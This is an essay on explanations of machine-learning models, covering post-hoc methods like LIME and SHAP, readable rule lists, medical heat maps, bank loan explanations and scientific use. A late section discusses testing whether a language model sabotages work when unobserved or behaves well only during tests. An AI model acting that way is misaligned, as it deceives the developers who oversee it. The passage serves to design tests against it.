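Two leading research teams have lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated December 3, 2026. Anthropic's team had long aimed to fully understand networks' mechanisms by breaking the networks into readable components, but a complete account has proved difficult. The team now favours work that can help with safety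 within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less.

Translating activations into text has proved easier, and Anthropic now monitors deployed models with systems built on tools that do this. Lindsey adds that they are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence.

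## When is an approximate explanation good enough?

Most people who rely on a model cannot look inside it. A radiologist may get a heat map with a network's diagnosis, and a loan applicant may get a list of reasons with a refusal. Defenders of these explanations mostly accept that the explanations do not reproduce the model's computation, but argue that they can still improve someone's understanding or decisions, as a simplified theory does in physics.

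### Falsehoods that help

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. This is true of an explanation of the whole model, but less clearly true of a local one. For example, a ReLU network is exactly linear in a small region around almost every input, so a linear formula can match the network there without being able to replace it.

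Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives a broader reply, which is that a simplification can be false and still succeed. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates a gas's pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ to the amount of gas $n$, with a constant $R$. It treats the particles as if they never interacted, which is false of every real gas. But physicists can put the interactions back as a series of corrections,

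$$\frac{PV}{nRT} = 1 + B\,\frac{n}{V} + C\left(\frac{n}{V}\right)^2 + \dots,$$

where $B$ and $C$ depend on the gas and its temperature. In a thin gas, $n/V$ is small and the corrections almost vanish. The law therefore distorts only what makes little difference under those conditions, and physicists can work out where it fails.

Sullivan contrasts this with a Dutch health institute's model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model treated nitrogen from roads as if it spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much blame on farms, and the institute later dropped the shortcut.

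Sullivan discusses a philosophical defence of LIME that compares it to the gas law, on the grounds that LIME simplifies the model and picks out the features that make a difference. Sullivan proposes ways to test whether LIME succeeds. Under the *elimination* rule, removing any combination of the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant must leave the model's decision unchanged. With ten such features, there are 1,023 combinations. Formal sufficient reasons satisfy a version of this rule by definition, but LIME and SHAP do not check it. Sullivan concludes that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all risk distorting things that make a difference.

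Sullivan also argues that nobody can judge a simplification without knowing its purpose. Advice on how to get a loan next time can leave out the applicant's age, even if age mattered most, because the applicant cannot change it. The same advice would mislead someone who wanted to know why the bank refused the loan. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) holds that a doctor or parole officer does not need a computer scientist's understanding of a model, and that a literally false account may give them the understanding they need.

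The strongest practical case for approximate explanations comes from medicine. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays with an AI system's help. Their accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher with heat maps than with the black box alone. The heat maps helped the radiologists follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. The paper also cites Wang and Yin, who found that explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when the input changed.

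These benefits do not depend on a heat map being faithful to the model. The map might help just by drawing a radiologist's eye to a suspicious spot, and a map from a different lesion detector could do that equally well. A hospital that only wants better diagnoses has little reason to care about the difference, because it can measure the diagnoses directly. But it has to measure them for its own system. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge other studies in which explanations led people to rely on a model more uncritically or made the joint decisions worse. They suggest precautions, such as making doctors record their own judgement before they see the model's output.

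### Models that people can read

Rudin's alternative is to train a model that needs no separate explanation. Her best-known example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
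4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in the Broward County data. It searches for the rule list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{\text{number of errors}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules},$$

where $n$ is the number of people in the training data. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an additional rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The search took less than a minute and provably found the best list. Its true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A long questionnaire also invites mistakes. If people mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries contain at least one error.

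With the rule list, a 19-year-old man can see that his age and sex decided the prediction, and can argue that they should not have. The rules could still be unfair, or too inaccurate for a court even if they are as accurate as COMPAS, but fairness and accuracy are easier to debate when everyone can see the rules.

Rudin reports similar results for other tabular data with meaningful features. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A readable model did as well as the black boxes and won a prize. In a project on electrical failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while reading the models exposed mistakes in the data, and correcting them helped much more. Rudin suspects that such cases are common because limited data usually allow many similarly accurate models, some of which are likely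 to be simple.

The case is weaker for images. Rudin describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. These similarities determine its answer, and it is about as accurate as the black box it is based on. However, the network computes each similarity from learned activations, so a reader can see that it treats two heads as similar but not whether it does so because of colour, shape or texture. None of Rudin's main examples involves language, and nobody has built a readable model that does what current language models do.

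Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A milder proposal would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This seems a reasonable minimum for tabular data, since it would show how much accuracy, if any, the public gains from a model that is harder to understand. It would also burden companies, because readable models take expertise to build and are harder to sell as trade secrets.

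### Finding bugs

A developer looking for bugs needs to know which features the model depends on. Local explanations can be good enough for this even if they are often wrong, because the developer only needs leads and can check them. Even Rudin accepts that an explanation would have exposed a medical network that relied on the word "portable", which was printed on X-rays and indicated the type of machine.

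Heat maps can highlight a hospital tag even in networks that ignore it, as Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found, so what they highlight needs to be checked. Oh and Jin (2026) describe a better test in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. DeGrave and colleagues had trained networks to detect a viral infection on chest X-rays, and heat maps highlighted the markers that distinguish the left side of the body from the right. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the networks did rely on the markers.

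This test works only if someone already suspects the markers. Testing on patients from other hospitals can reveal a problem that nobody suspects, and the networks lost about half their performance on those patients. Rudin's discussion suggests another easy check, drawing the heat map for a wrong answer too. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same, so neither shows why the network assigned one label rather than the other.

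### Contesting a decision

When a bank explains a rejection to an applicant, the two have conflicting interests, a problem that doesn't arise when a developer uses an explanation to debug a model. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that this conflict defeats the purpose of the explanation. The bank can choose the explainer, its settings, the model and the data used for comparison, and it has a strong incentive to choose an explanation that nobody can challenge.

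A bank can choose an explanation that hides a model's bias without stating anything false. Suppose the model penalizes women, and the bank uses the marginal version of SHAP to explain why it refused a woman a loan. Her sex gets a negative attribution if the bank compares her with all applicants, but exactly zero if it compares her only with other women, because sex never varies in that comparison. Counterfactual explanations give the bank just as much choice. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

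Hatherley and colleagues object that human experts also give biased and incomplete reasons, and people rely on them anyway. But Bordt and colleagues point out that trust in a human expert usually grows over a long relationship, in which people can test what the expert tells them. A rejected applicant gets only one letter, so they can't build trust this way.

To contest a decision, the applicant mostly needs facts about the model's outputs, such as whether the bank would have decided differently if only her sex had been different, and whether it refuses women more often than men with similar finances. An independent examiner who can query the model can establish both. Bordt and colleagues advise such an examiner to ignore the bank's explanations. The examiner's tests may resemble LIME or SHAP, but the examiner chooses which comparisons to make.

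Applicants without an examiner have only the bank's letter. A counterfactual is probably the most useful thing the letter could contain, since it states one definite output and a regulator could require the bank to honour it.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that one cannot infer a model's local slope from a SHAP value. They recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times. In an invented example, a bank grants loans if its model predicts a default risk below 10%. It refuses an applicant with a credit score of 640 whose predicted risk is 12%.

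**Question.** Would a higher credit score, up to 680, get this applicant the loan if everything else on the form stayed the same?

**Queries.** Run the model on 41 copies of the form, one for each whole-number score from 640 to 680.

The decision rule is to recommend the lowest score at which the risk is below 10% and stays below 10% at every higher score up to 680. If there is no such score, the rule is not to advise the applicant to raise their score.

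| Credit score | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 640 to 654 | 12.0% to 10.3% | refuse |
| 655 to 663 | 9.8% to 9.5% | grant |
| 664 to 671 | 10.4% to 10.1% | refuse |
| 672 to 680 | 9.7% to 9.0% | grant |

The rule recommends 672. A counterfactual search for the smallest change would return 655, which is correct, but an applicant who then reached 665 would be refused again. The slope at 640 would show only that the risk falls at first as the score rises. Credit scores are whole numbers, so the 41 queries cover every score in the range and nothing has to be estimated.

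The queries don't cover every possible income, so the examiner needs a limit on how fast the output can change. If it changes by at most $L$ per unit and the queries are $h$ apart, the output at any point in the range differs from the output at the nearest query by at most $Lh/2$. With queries every £100 and a limit of 0.01 percentage points per pound, the difference is at most half a percentage point. The examiner should then require a risk below 9.5% at every query to ensure that it stays below 10% across the range.

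The method becomes impractical when many features change together. Ten features with 41 values each have about $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ combinations, so an examiner would have to sample them or ask a narrower question. The queries may also leave out related changes to the form. Someone who raises a credit score by paying off debt also changes the entry for debt, so the examiner should change such entries together. For this reason, Sullivan treats advice to applicants as a question about the world as well as the model.

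### Scientific discovery

A scientist may train a model on patient data to learn about a disease. For this purpose, none of the three claims is enough, even if true. Oh and Jin point out that reliability measures how well a model's predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well an explanation matches the model. Neither measures how closely the way the model works matches the way the disease works.

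One example is a network that recognises sick patients by how staff position them for an X-ray. If sick and healthy patients are positioned differently in every hospital, the network passes every test on new patients, and a faithful explanation correctly shows that it uses position. More data of the same kind cannot separate position from disease, but X-rays from a ward that positions everyone the same way could.

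The problem remains even if the model predicts correctly for every possible patient. Suppose a disease appears when exactly one of two genes is active, and the body detects this the way the first XOR network does. A scientist whose model works like the second XOR network could predict the disease perfectly, describe the model's hidden units correctly, and still be wrong about the biology.

Researchers often use explanations of a model to draw conclusions about the world anyway. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. They then simulated data with a known linear relationship and found that the explanations typically failed to match the true effects, often even in sign. This happened even when the features were independent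 and the model predicted well.

For SHAP, part of the reason is that even in a linear model with independent features, an attribution is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. Suppose each advertisement sells two more units and the average shop runs ten advertisements. A shop that runs seven gets an attribution of $2 \times (7-10) = -6$, which a reader could take to mean that advertising reduces sales. Dividing by the distance from the average, $-3$, recovers the coefficient of 2. Ragodos and colleagues found that this correction helped but did not remove the mismatch, since the black box may have learned the wrong relationship.

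They conclude that explanations should suggest hypotheses about data, not confirm them. Oh and Jin hold the stricter view that even a hypothesis worth pursuing needs some support from theory, related evidence or a possible experiment. Their argument shows that a scientist has to test the features a reliable model uses on the disease itself, for instance by changing the suspected cause and watching what happens, but it does not show that those features are poor leads.

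### Checking for dangerous tendencies

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a language model would sabotage its work if nobody seemed to be checking. This question is about situations the developer has not tried, and often about whether the model represents the difference between a test and ordinary use. Answering it therefore requires the third claim, about internal representations, for which local explanations are least useful. Applied to a harmless answer, LIME covers only that prompt and copies of it with words removed. A model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only during tests could give the same outputs on all of these prompts, and so get the same explanation.

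A more direct test is to run the model on pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether they show signs of being a test, and compare how often it misbehaves. If the developer finds an internal pattern that seems to represent "this is a test", removing it should change the behaviour in the predicted way, while removing a random pattern of the same size should not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test in their experiment with the hidden reward.

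Such tests can also miss sabotage. If 300 independent runs show none, the developer can be 95% confident that the sabotage rate is below 1% in scenarios drawn the same way. But a model that sabotages one task in a thousand has a 74% chance of passing all 300 runs, and it would sabotage about a thousand tasks in a million. The result also doesn't rule out sabotage set off by a trigger that the scenarios never contain.

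### What should accompany an explanation?

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) complains that technical work on explanations often neglects what the people who receive them are trying to do. An explanation should therefore begin with the question it is meant to answer, and Sullivan adds that users should know it is a simplification. They also need enough detail to judge how far it applies. For a loan decision, the details might look like this:

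| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Components | 12 entries on the form, with income in four ranges; values from past applicants replace the originals |
| Neighbourhood | 5,000 altered forms, most of which differ from the original in at least three entries |
| Fidelity | skill of 0.74 over all altered forms and 0.26 over the closest 200, compared with always predicting the average score |
| Validity | 4% of the altered forms describe impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job |

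The components show what the explanation could not have detected, such as an income threshold in the middle of a range. The neighbourhood shows how far from this applicant the explainer's evidence was drawn. The two skill scores, which measure improvement over a simple reference, show that the explanation fits much worse near the applicant's actual form than on average. If the score for the closest forms were zero or less, the bank should withhold the explanation.

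Even good figures on every line would not prove that the model uses the listed features, so the bank should also change only the top-ranked feature, rerun the model and tell the applicant the new score.
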